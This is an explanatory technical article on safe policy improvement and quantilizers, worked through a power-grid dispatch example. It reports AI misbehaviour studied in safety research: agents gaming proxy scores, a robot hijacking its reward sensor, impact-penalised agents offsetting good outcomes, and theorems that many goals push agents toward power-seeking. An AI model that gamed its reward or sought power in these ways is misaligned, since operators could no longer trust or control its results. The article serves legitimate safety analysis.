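Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid, where an agent has to travel from one corner to the opposite one. The agent moves in the direction it chooses only 75 percent of the time. The baseline policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 random data sets, trained a policy on each and recorded the average performance across all runs and across the worst 1 percent.

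On average, ordinary learning improved on the baseline, but it sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and a lucky result could make one of them look excellent. The looser version of SPIBB performed better than the baseline even in its worst 1 percent of runs.

Other cautious methods performed worse. One that maximised performance under the worst plausible model learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal. Another subtracted a penalty for rarely tried actions. With a penalty setting of 0.003, its average performance was excellent, but at 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it began to avoid the goal. Even at 0.003, it had some catastrophic runs on small data sets.

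The quality of the baseline also mattered. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, ordinary learning was safe when the baseline was poor, because a poor baseline was easy to beat, and SPIBB's conservative approach limited its gains on small data sets. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1 percent of runs. SPIBB therefore helps an operator most when the current policy is already good and there is little data to improve it with.

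The last test used a simulated helicopter controlled by a neural network. With no count threshold, the trained network performed much worse than the baseline on average. With any threshold of at least 1, it performed better than the baseline on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more, its average in the worst 10 percent of runs was also better than the baseline's.

### How much data the guarantee needs

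The thresholds that worked in these experiments were around 5 to 20, far too low for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) calculated the threshold for a small problem with 25 states and 5 actions. A boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline policy scores about 30 and the best possible policy scores 43.

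They asked for 95 percent confidence that the new policy would be no more than 8 points worse than the baseline, not counting the predicted improvement. They print a threshold of 1,832,114 observations for each combination of state and action, but their inputs give about 2.07 million (the printed figure corresponds to 5 percent confidence). Both numbers are too large to be practical, and they left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because it would have copied the baseline.

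In performance tests on the same problem, a threshold of 7 worked best. For that threshold, the formula gives a guaranteed maximum loss of about 4,300 points, but the total reward can only be between 0 and 80, so no loss could exceed 80 points anyway. The good results at that threshold are evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

The grid's operators would be worse off, because a combination of state and action that occurred hourly would take 236 years to reach 2.07 million observations, and a real grid has far more than 25 states. The required number of observations grows roughly in proportion to the number of states because of the $S\log 2$ in $L$. With 100 states and everything else unchanged, it would be about 6.3 million.

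A softer rule looked like a way to get more improvement from the same data. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, give each state an error budget $\epsilon$ and require

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a|x) - \pi_b(a|x)\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $e(x,a)$ measures the uncertainty about action $a$ in state $x$ and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the count. Changing the probability of an action with 4 observations by 1 percentage point uses as much of the budget as changing one with 100 observations by 5 points. This replaces the sharp division at $N_\wedge$ with a gradual one.

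Their main safety proof assumed that the uncertainty about the next state and action is, on average, less than $1/\gamma$ times the current uncertainty. At $\gamma = 0.95$, this allows an increase of only about 5 percent per step. Scholl and colleagues found a simple counterexample, in which a starting state leads at random to one of several final states. With 400 visits to the start and four final states, each final state gets about 100 visits, so its uncertainty is twice that of the start.

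Two final states are enough to break the assumption for any $\gamma$ above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues used, and found no case where it held for discount factors above 0.6. The assumption would probably fail on a grid too, because one decision on Monday can lead to many different states on Tuesday.

They repaired the proof by also requiring the new policy to choose actions that look at least as good as the baseline's in every state. They then tested the repaired method on the boat problem, with a baseline that scored 29.5 and a guaranteed minimum of 21.5. After a million steps of data, its worst 1 percent of runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper estimate of the uncertainty. Another method reached 38.0 with a guaranteed minimum of 37.6, but its guarantee assumes normally distributed errors and ignores correlations between them.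 With 5,000 steps, all three were within 0.2 points of the baseline. The guarantees held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests that they are stricter than necessary.

### A running allowance for losses

SPIBB has only old data, but operators who can try new methods on the real grid may limit their total losses instead. *Conservative Bandits*, by Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), studies a bandit problem in which one of the options is a default with average reward $\mu_0$. With high probability, after every round $t$, the options the agent has chosen so far must satisfy

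$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mu_{(i)} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

where $\mu_{(i)}$ is the average reward of the option it chose in round $i$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the agent must always have earned at least 90 percent of what the default would have earned.

In each round, a standard exploration rule suggests an option. The agent then makes a pessimistic estimate of what its total reward would be if it tried that option. If the estimate still satisfies the condition, the agent tries the option. Otherwise, it takes the default. Each round in which the agent takes the default, or an option that beats it, adds to the allowance for later experiments.

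A required share of the baseline only makes sense if savings have a meaningful zero, so we again measure them against the weekly budget. The status quo saves 200,000 dollars a week, so with $\alpha = 0.1$, each week adds 20,000 dollars to the allowance. If a new method might save nothing, the operators can first try it in week 10. If it might cause a blackout, which would leave them 19.8 million dollars over budget, they have to wait until week 1,000.

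This caution slows down learning. Wu and colleagues show that it adds a loss that grows as $\alpha$ or the default's reward gets smaller. The condition also limits only the running total, so a bad week can follow a long run of good ones without violating it.

### How strong should the evidence be?

Even when operators have measured real results, random variation can make a worse plan look better. The usual response in medicine is to adopt a new treatment only if it beats standard care by a statistically significant amount, which is a baseline-relative cutoff with a margin of about 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. If the operators treated the simulator's errors the same way, the margin would be 8.8 points with an error correlation of 0.9 and 27.7 points with independent errors.

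In *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, Manski and Tetenov (2020) argue that requiring statistical significance often demands too much evidence. In one trial, 19 of 99 patients died with a new drug combination and 25 of 100 died with standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial's report concluded that there was "no benefit". Manski and Tetenov would instead use what they call the empirical success rule, which chooses the treatment with the better observed average. This amounts to setting the required margin of improvement to zero.

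They compare the two rules by expected loss, meaning the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by how much worse it is. Suppose mortality is really 25 percent with standard care and 20 percent with the new drug. In a trial of this size, doctors using the significance test would adopt the drug 13.2 percent of the time. The expected loss is $0.868 \times 0.05$, or about 4.3 deaths per 100 patients. Doctors using the empirical success rule would adopt the drug 78.8 percent of the time, for an expected loss of about 1.1 deaths per 100.

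If the drug is worse, with a mortality of 30 percent, the test leads to the wrong choice only 0.3 percent of the time, compared with roughly 20 percent for the empirical success rule. But using the test instead of the rule then prevents only about 1 death per 100 patients, whereas it results in 3 more deaths per 100 when the drug is better.

Manski and Tetenov then look for the combination of mortality rates that makes each rule's expected loss as large as possible:

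| Rule | Patients per treatment | Largest expected loss, in deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | 100 | 7.1 |
| Empirical success | 100 | 1.2 |
| Significance test | 4,000 | 1.15 |

So the test needs about 40 times as many patients as the simpler rule to do equally well. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, had already argued that statistical power, the usual basis for choosing a trial's size, is at most loosely connected to choosing treatments well. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* gives the example of an intervention that saved money and improved health. Reducing the number of patients in its trial made a significant result less likely but hardly changed the case for adopting it.

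Because the test favors the baseline, it can also miss the best option. Manski and Tetenov consider a trial with 500 patients on standard care, which has 25 percent mortality, and 250 on each of four new drugs, which have 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent mortality. The empirical success rule leads to the best drug in 93 percent of trials, compared with 70.6 percent for a significance test that adjusts for multiple comparisons. The test leads to standard care in 25.7 percent of trials and to the second-best drug in only 3.8 percent, although that drug has lower mortality than standard care.

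The conventional error rates are also hard to defend. Trials usually allow a 5 percent chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and up to a 20 percent chance of missing one that is. *The Quantile Performance of Statistical Treatment Rules Using Hypothesis Tests* (Manski and Tetenov, 2014) calls this asymmetry illogical for making decisions. It suggests that a regulator who can accept a 20 percent chance of one error might do better with equal chances of both, each below 20 percent. But that analysis considers only how likely errors are, so it isn't suitable when one error would cost 20 million dollars and the other a few thousand.

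The case for a zero margin depends on conditions that AI plans may not meet. Manski and Tetenov accept that deferring to standard care may be reasonable when it is known to work well. They justify giving standard care no preference for COVID-19 because it was itself untested. They also assume that researchers chose the treatments carefully, had no financial conflict of interest and reported every outcome that matters to patients. The dispatch planner fails most of these conditions. The status quo has supplied power reliably for years, the planner generates schedules without anyone checking them first, and the simulator leaves out the cost of restarting coal units.

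Another difference is that a doctor choosing between two treatments has to pick one, while a planner that rejects a schedule can draw another with almost no effort. In the earlier dispatch table, raising the margin from 0 to 9 raises the expected true value from 6.0 to 9.0 points, even though the simulator scores every ordinary schedule perfectly.

The other difference is the size of the worst outcome. For two options with $n$ observations each and outcomes that span a range $V$, the expected loss under the empirical success rule is at most about $0.43\,V/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 real weeks of each schedule and outcomes within a range of 100 points, this bound is 4.3 points. If a blackout widens the range to 1,100 points, the bound rises to 47 points. The rule is therefore good for choosing between two ordinary schedules after a real trial, but poor for detecting that one of them occasionally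 blacks out the city.

### Bad baselines and moving baselines

A plan can improve on the status quo and still be unacceptable. If the current schedule has a 5 percent chance of causing a blackout each week, a schedule with a 4 percent chance is an improvement. An operator who approved it because of the comparison would still expect about two blackouts a year. (If the status quo suddenly gets worse, the bar also falls with it.)

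An absolute ceiling on risk prevents this, because a plan has to meet it regardless of what the plan replaces. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Under British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

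When the baseline moves, harm can build up gradually. Suppose a grid starts with a weekly blackout risk of one in 1,000, and each new planner may raise the risk by up to a tenth over the previous one. After 24 replacements, the risk could be nearly ten times as high, even though no single comparison would have shown an increase of more than a tenth. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem for AI companies that measure marginal risk, the increase in risk over a chosen baseline. If companies also use each other's latest models as baselines, each release can make the next one look acceptable.

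Guarantees of safe improvement can weaken in the same way. If each update is guaranteed with 95 percent confidence to lose no more than 8 points, and each new policy becomes the next baseline, five updates could lose a total of 40 points. The confidence that all five guarantees hold could be as low as 75 percent. Manski and Tetenov raise a related difficulty in medicine, where new evidence can change the standard of care that later trials have to beat. They say the consequences for patients are unclear.

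The argument for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a search engine, refusing to release a model that repeats them may prevent very little harm. European transport regulation also uses a relative rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. That rule allows no increase in risk, so risk can't gradually rise if the measurements are accurate. In the grid example, risk can build up because the rule allows a small increase each time and then resets the baseline.

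The operators can keep the relative comparison but fix its starting point, by measuring every new planner against the grid's original blackout risk as well as against the planner it would replace. Conservative bandits already work like this, because the default never changes and all losses count against the same allowance. The drawback is that an old baseline eventually becomes easy to beat and shares fewer errors with new plans. The comparison with the current planner makes up for this.

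A baseline can also move up too quickly. Under a margin of 9, accepted schedules in the dispatch example score 14.7 on average. If a schedule with that score becomes the new status quo and the margin stays at 9, the next schedule has to score at least 23.7. At that cutoff, about one accepted schedule in ten is an exploit, and the expected true value is about −77 points. The operators would need to reduce the margin as the status quo improved, and eventually stop looking for improvements until they had a better simulator.

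### When doing nothing is the baseline

Researchers who study side effects often compare an AI agent's actions with inaction, and some formal safety specifications also include a do-nothing clause. An impact measure reduces the agent's reward more the more the agent changes the world relative to a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), shows that some baselines can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work.

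In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent gets a reward for removing it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent can collect its reward, then avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. They call this offsetting. A dispatch planner with the same kind of penalty might earn a reward for refilling a reservoir that was about to run dry, then drain it again the next day.

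Using the starting state as the baseline removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to prevent any change, including changes that people make. If a customer is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, the agent may stop them because the sushi was on the belt in the starting state.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as a change. The customer's meal would go ahead if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for allowing it.

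However, stepwise inaction gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself. Suppose the planner opens a floodgate on Monday, and the water will reach a village on Wednesday unless someone closes the gate. If the penalty counts effects far enough ahead, the planner is penalised on Monday for the coming flood. On Tuesday, the baseline already includes the open gate and the flood, so closing the gate counts as a further change and may add to the penalty. The original inaction baseline handles this case correctly because the gate stays shut if the planner never acts. Without some judgement of which outcomes are good, neither baseline can distinguish useful offsetting, which undoes damage, from harmful offsetting, which undoes a benefit.

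## What does a percentile cutoff guarantee?

A percentile cutoff can limit expected harm even when nobody knows which plans are harmful, because it limits how much more likely any plan can become than it was in the reference distribution. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proved this in her 2015 paper on quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction $q$ of a reference distribution.

### Taylor's bound

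Let $P(p)$ be the probability of plan $p$ in the reference distribution. If no plans tie at the threshold $M_q$, a quantilizer chooses $p$ with probability

$$Q(p) = \begin{cases} P(p)/q & \text{if } U(p) > M_q, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The factor of $1/q$ is the one from first-acceptable-plan search, with $q$ as the pass rate. If the grid has 1,000 past schedules and $q$ is 0.1, each of the top 100 schedules has a probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. When several plans tie at the threshold, the quantilizer shares the leftover probability among them, and none gets more than $P(p)/q$. So for every plan,

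$$Q(p) \le \frac{P(p)}{q}.$$

Now let $h(p)$ be the harm plan $p$ does, which may be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by $h(p)$ and adding up over all plans gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_p Q(p)\,h(p) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_p P(p)\,h(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[h]}{q}.$$

According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The proof doesn't use the proxy score, so the bound holds however wrong the simulator is. It also holds for every measure of harm at once. For example, if $h$ is 1 for a blackout and 0 otherwise, the bound limits the probability of a blackout.

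Harm has to be non-negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The operators therefore can't let one plan's benefits cancel another plan's harm when they calculate the average.

### Why no other rule does better

Suppose another selection rule gives some plan $p^*$ a probability greater than $P(p^*)/q$. If $p^*$ does harm $1/P(p^*)$ and every other plan is harmless, the average harm in the reference distribution is 1, but the expected harm under this rule is more than $1/q$. A rule can therefore keep expected harm within $1/q$ times the reference average, for every kind of harm, only if it never makes a plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is in the reference distribution.

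A quantilizer gives the top-scoring plan as much probability as that limit allows, then does the same for the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This gives it the highest expected proxy score of any rule that satisfies the bound, although another rule might have a higher expected true value if the operators know something about where the simulator goes wrong.

The same argument explains why a quantilizer chooses at random. If the operators always ran the schedule at the 95th percentile of their record, that schedule would become 1,000 times as likely as before, and it might be the one that causes a blackout. A rule that subtracts a penalty for unusual plans and then takes the top result has the same problem, because it also selects a single plan. If a rule can choose plans that never occur in the reference distribution, their expected harm has no limit.

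### Setting q from a harm budget

If the operators can tolerate an expected harm of $B$, the bound tells them how selective they can be:

$$q \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[h]}{B}.$$

Suppose the reference distribution has the same mix of schedules as the planner's proposals in the earlier dispatch example. One schedule in 1,000 is an exploit that does 1,000 points of harm, so if we count only blackouts, the average harm is 1 point a week. If the operators can tolerate 10 points (200,000 dollars) of harm a week, $q$ has to be at least 0.1.

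In this case the expected harm equals the bound of 10 points, because all the exploits score 60 and fall in the top tenth, where they make up 1 percent of the schedules.

If the tolerated harm is below the reference average, the formula gives a $q$ above 1, which is impossible, so the operators would need a safer reference distribution. If they tolerate at most one blackout in 1,000 weeks, which is the reference average here, $q$ must be 1 and no selection is possible. To use $q = 0.1$ with that limit, they would need a reference distribution that averages at most one blackout in 10,000 weeks.

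Estimating the average harm is difficult when harm is rare. Even if 1,000 past schedules caused no blackouts, the operators could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true blackout rate was below 0.3 percent. At that rate the average harm would be 3 points, and a budget of 10 points would require a $q$ of at least 0.3.

### Best-of-n has the same kind of bound

A best-of-$n$ planner can return a plan only if it draws that plan at least once. If it draws from the reference distribution $P$, the chance of drawing a given plan $p$ is at most $nP(p)$, so its expected harm is at most $n$ times the reference average. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$.

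The quantilizer gets more value than best-of-10 from the same allowance. In the dispatch example, both methods return an exploit about 1 percent of the time, but the quantilizer has an expected true value of 7.4 points, compared with 5.3 for best-of-10. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every schedule in the top tenth by the full factor of 10. Best-of-10 approaches that factor only for the very highest scores, and it sometimes returns schedules from outside the top tenth.

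Sriraman and Block's method, which picks at random from the top $K$ of $N$ draws, has a similar bound. A plan appears $NP(p)$ times on average among the draws, and each appearance has at most a $1/K$ chance of being picked, so the plan becomes at most $N/K$ times as likely. Best-of-10 keeps 1 schedule out of 10. Keeping 100 out of 1,000 gives the same bound and a higher average score.

### When quantilizing beats imitation

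A quantilizer with $q = 1$ imitates the reference distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to plans that occur in that distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked when an intermediate $q$ gives a better guarantee than either extreme.

He splits a plan's true value into its score and a hidden part, so that $U^*(p) = U(p) + I(p)$. The operators don't know $I$, but they assume that its average over the reference distribution is at least $-k$. This means the people who supplied the reference plans may have left something important out of the score, but they rarely got it badly wrong in their own plans. For the dispatch schedules, $I$ is −1,060 for an exploit and 0 for everything else, so $k$ is 1.06.

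Suppose that no plan is better than its score by more than $c$. A quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With $c = 0$, the simulator may overrate schedules but never underrates them. The dispatch example then gives these guarantees:

| $q$ | Average score | Allowance for hidden harm | Guaranteed expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
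| 1 (imitation) | 0.1 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.185 | 14.7 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 30.3 | 106 | −76 |

So a harm budget of 10 points permits $q = 0.1$, but the operators would do better to stop at 0.185. Lowering $q$ is worthwhile only while the average score rises faster than $k/q$. If all the schedules had similar scores, imitation would be best, because selection would add risk and barely improve the score.

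The guarantee is sensitive to $c$. If some schedules could be 5 points better than their scores, the guarantee at $q = 0.1$ would drop by 45 points, from 7.4 to about −38. Hidden gains in the other 90 percent of schedules could offset much larger hidden losses in the top 10 percent, so the overall average would still look acceptable.

Carey shows that if hidden gains have no upper limit, quantilizing is never the best choice by this standard. When hidden losses are at most $c$, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top-scoring plan or imitating. For example, if no schedule could be more than 20 points worse than its score, running one that scores 60 would guarantee at least 40 points. When neither gains nor losses have a limit, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

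(A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, claims that the guarantee requires an upper limit on hidden cost. Carey's theorem requires an upper limit on hidden gains instead. Losses can be as large as you like if the average is finite.)

MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose half of all schedules have a hidden benefit of 200 points, and the other half, which score higher, have a hidden harm of 200 points. The hidden effects average zero under imitation, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks only from the top-scoring tenth of schedules, so it loses 200 points every time.

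### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real aim:

| Task | Real aim | Proxy score | Recorded attempts | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Get a car out of a valley quickly | Distance to the right | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Stay up and move forward | Average forward lean | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
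| Video Pinball | A high game score without trapping the ball | Game score | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The reference distribution for each task was a set of recordings of people playing. Carey recorded the Mountain Car attempts himself, produced the Hopper ones with a student volunteer, and took the pinball ones from a public collection. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the recordings by proxy score and trained a neural network to copy only the top fraction $q$. He reported results for $q$ values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

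The quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than the maximiser in all three tasks. In Hopper, only the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was much better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true of the maximiser but not of imitation.

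The theorem favours quantilizing only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three tasks in which hidden gains have an upper limit. Yet the clear success came in Hopper, where the theorem gives no guarantee. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The top 1 percent of recordings is about 38 attempts in Hopper but only 4 in pinball, and a network can't learn much from 4 games. Carey also notes that his quantilizers only approximate the theoretical one, because they learn from samples and copy them imperfectly.

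### A fixed cutoff with a similar guarantee

A fixed cutoff can give a similar guarantee if the agent chooses at random among everything above it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sees a reward between 0 and 1 in every state it visits. In a few corrupt states, the reward it sees is wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

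Their agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays. Suppose $m$ of the $S$ states are corrupt and $S_\delta$ states meet the cutoff. In the worst case, all the corrupt states meet it and are really worth nothing, so the agent's average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{S_\delta}\right).$$

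A higher cutoff increases the first factor, but fewer good states meet it, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt one. To find the best cutoff, Everitt and colleagues assume that at least half of all states are worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more, and so on. The best cutoff is then $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/S}$. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the cutoff is about 0.968. At least 3.2 percent of states meet it, so the agent picks a corrupt one at most about 1 time in 32, and its average true reward is within about 0.06 of the maximum.

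How well random choice works depends on whether the agent chooses among actions or among the states they lead to. Suppose one high-reward action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that chooses randomly among the actions ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while an agent that chooses randomly between the two states picks the good one half the time. The dispatch operators would face this problem if their planner could produce thousands of near-copies of one exploit. A reference distribution of past human schedules avoids it, because the planner can't add schedules to that distribution.

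Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning and softmax are standard learning agents, and the last column is what an exactly even choice among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would earn:

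| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Cutoff 0.2 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the agent did about as well as it would have by choosing evenly among the admitted tiles. All three cutoffs admit the same tiles, so their results should also have matched with one goal tile. They didn't, and at 0.5 and 0.8 the agent evidently spent most of its time on the corrupt tile. The experiment therefore supports random choice among high-reward states but provides little evidence about where to set the cutoff.

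The formula for $\delta$ requires knowing the share of corrupt states, just as the rule for $q$ requires knowing the average harm. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent could adjust the cutoff itself as it gains experience. It couldn't do so from the observed rewards alone, because a corrupt state and a good one can have the same observed reward. They also describe a version for tasks where the agent can't stay in one place, but its guarantee is much weaker and they consider it impractical to run.

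### Where does a safe reference distribution come from?

The bound is a multiple of the average harm of the distribution the plans actually come from. Suppose the operators take the top tenth of their past schedules as the standard but let the AI planner supply the candidates. If 40 percent of its proposals meet the standard and 5 percent are exploits, one accepted schedule in eight is an exploit, and the expected harm is 125 points instead of 10.

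Drawing only from past schedules would avoid this, but then the operators could never run a new one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers the alternative of training a language model on human writing, asking it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task, and quantilizing over its answers. The model may imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person gives better plans but also makes harmful ones more likely. As $q$ gets smaller, stranger answers become more likely to be selected, such as the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

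Small errors in the imitation matter too. Suppose a model trained on the dispatchers' schedules produces an exploit once in 100 draws instead of once in 1,000. The error affects fewer than 1 percent of its schedules, and the operators might never notice it. But the average harm rises from 1 point to 10, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would cause 100 points of harm a week.

The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to a language model, because whatever makes the result more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A commenter replies that quantilizing was meant to be safer than maximising, not to make language models safer, in cases where the reference distribution really is safe and the task needs only light selection. That seems right. It also means the guarantee is only as good as the evidence that the reference distribution is safe, which the theorem takes as given.

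MIRI mentions a possible way to avoid the trade-off, "targeted impact" quantilization, which is meant to keep impact low only within a restricted domain. The forum post found no source for the improvement, since the resulting algorithm looked the same.

### Compounding over many steps

So far the planner has chosen a whole week's schedule at once. If it instead makes $T$ separate decisions and quantilizes each one, a particular sequence of decisions can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as it would be without quantilizing.

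For example, suppose that releasing more water through a hydroelectric dam saves fuel. One day with a release in the top tenth is harmless, but seven in a row empty the reservoir and cause a blackout. If the dispatchers' releases vary independently from day to day, this happens in one week out of 10 million. A planner that quantilizes each day with $q = 0.1$ and prefers larger releases causes a blackout every week. If it quantilizes over whole weeks instead, the chance of a blackout in any given week is at most one in a million.

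The compounding doesn't happen if each day's harm depends only on that day's decision. Each day's expected harm is then at most $1/q$ times its usual level, and so is the total. But it is hard to know whether this condition holds, since the reservoir looks perfectly safe to anyone who checks one day at a time.

To keep the overall factor at 10 without that assumption, the operators could use a milder daily cutoff of $q = 10^{-1/7}$, or about 0.72. If the planner made a decision every hour, the cutoff would be 0.986, which is hardly any selection. Quantilizing over whole weeks avoids this, but the operators then have to know how often the dispatchers would produce each week's sequence of decisions, including rare combinations. Harm could also build up from one week to the next, and then the factor would compound even with a weekly cutoff.

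### How much can a small q achieve?

Choosing from the top fraction $q$ of a distribution amounts to $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of optimisation, the number of times the distribution must be halved to narrow it down that far. This is 3.3 bits at $q = 0.1$ and about 10 at $q = 0.001$. Each extra bit doubles both the number of plans the planner has to draw and the possible harm.

A stricter cutoff loosens the bound on harm, which limits how far a quantilizer can improve on its reference distribution. Suppose an excellent schedule combines ten independent improvements, each found in one of every ten human schedules. The combination occurs once in 10 billion schedules, so finding it takes about 33 bits of selection, and the bound on harm is 10 billion times the reference average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues on these grounds that quantilizing would probably be less effective than training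 a bigger model for longer. A commenter suggests training a second model on the selected plans, which would reduce the sampling needed but wouldn't change the bound.

A more fundamental objection is that a quantilizer is only a maximiser with a short output. If an agent could choose any computer program up to 10 bits longer than some fixed minimum, it would do roughly as well as a quantilizer that sampled from the top thousandth of all programs. Anyone who doubts that short outputs make a maximiser safe should doubt quantilizers too. But this comparison depends on a reference distribution that covers every program. If the reference distribution is a record of what dispatchers have done, most of those programs aren't in it, and the safety comes from leaving them out, while the small number of bits only stops the planner from moving far from the record.

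### Trimming the top

The operators can add an upper limit to a percentile cutoff, as they can to a fixed one. In the dispatch example, if they discard the top 1 percent of schedules and choose at random from the next 9 percent, they remove every exploit and raise the expected true value from 7.4 points to about 16.7.

Trimming slightly weakens the worst-case guarantee, because each remaining schedule becomes 11.1 times as likely instead of 10 times, and it also lowers the average score. Trimming helps only if the operators have reason to think that the errors are concentrated at the top. If exploits made up 3 percent of the distribution, discarding the top 1 percent would leave two-thirds of them, and these would make up 22 percent of the schedules the planner chose from.

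If the operators knew exactly how the errors were distributed, they wouldn't need a random choice. They could work out which percentile has the highest expected true value and always take the plan there. But small changes in the assumed tail of the errors can greatly change which percentile is best, and the tail is the part they know least about. A quantilizer with no upper limit is the cautious choice for operators who know the average harm but don't know which plans cause it.

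### Power-seeking

An agent that settles for a good enough plan may still tend to gain resources or keep its options open. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, using the video game Pac-Man as an example. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximiser chooses to survive under four of the six, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

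A satisficer that picks at random from outcomes worth at least 3 shows a weaker version of the same tendency. It always survives under the two of the six assignments that give death a utility of 0. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it survives half the time.

The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, where the larger one contains $n$ copies of the smaller. For any utility function, shuffling its values among the outcomes in every possible way gives at least $n$ times as many versions that favour the larger set as versions that favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximisers, satisficers, best-of-$n$ and quantilizers. Since an agent with more power can reach more outcomes, they conclude that most goals would lead agents of these kinds to seek power.

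The result for quantilizers assumes a uniform reference distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely, but a record of human decisions is far from uniform. If one plan in a million in the record seizes control of something, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses such a plan at most once in 100,000 decisions. MIRI uses the same reasoning to answer the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since handing over to a maximiser would be very unusual under the reference distribution. The theorem also counts all shuffled goals equally, and the goals people give an AI system may not be typical of them.

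Heitzig, whose planners aim for a target instead of a maximum, accepts that Turner's argument applies to satisficers and quantilizers. He recommends neither, partly because unsafe ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. Instead, he proposes choosing among the plans that meet the target by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power or how many resources each plan would give the agent.

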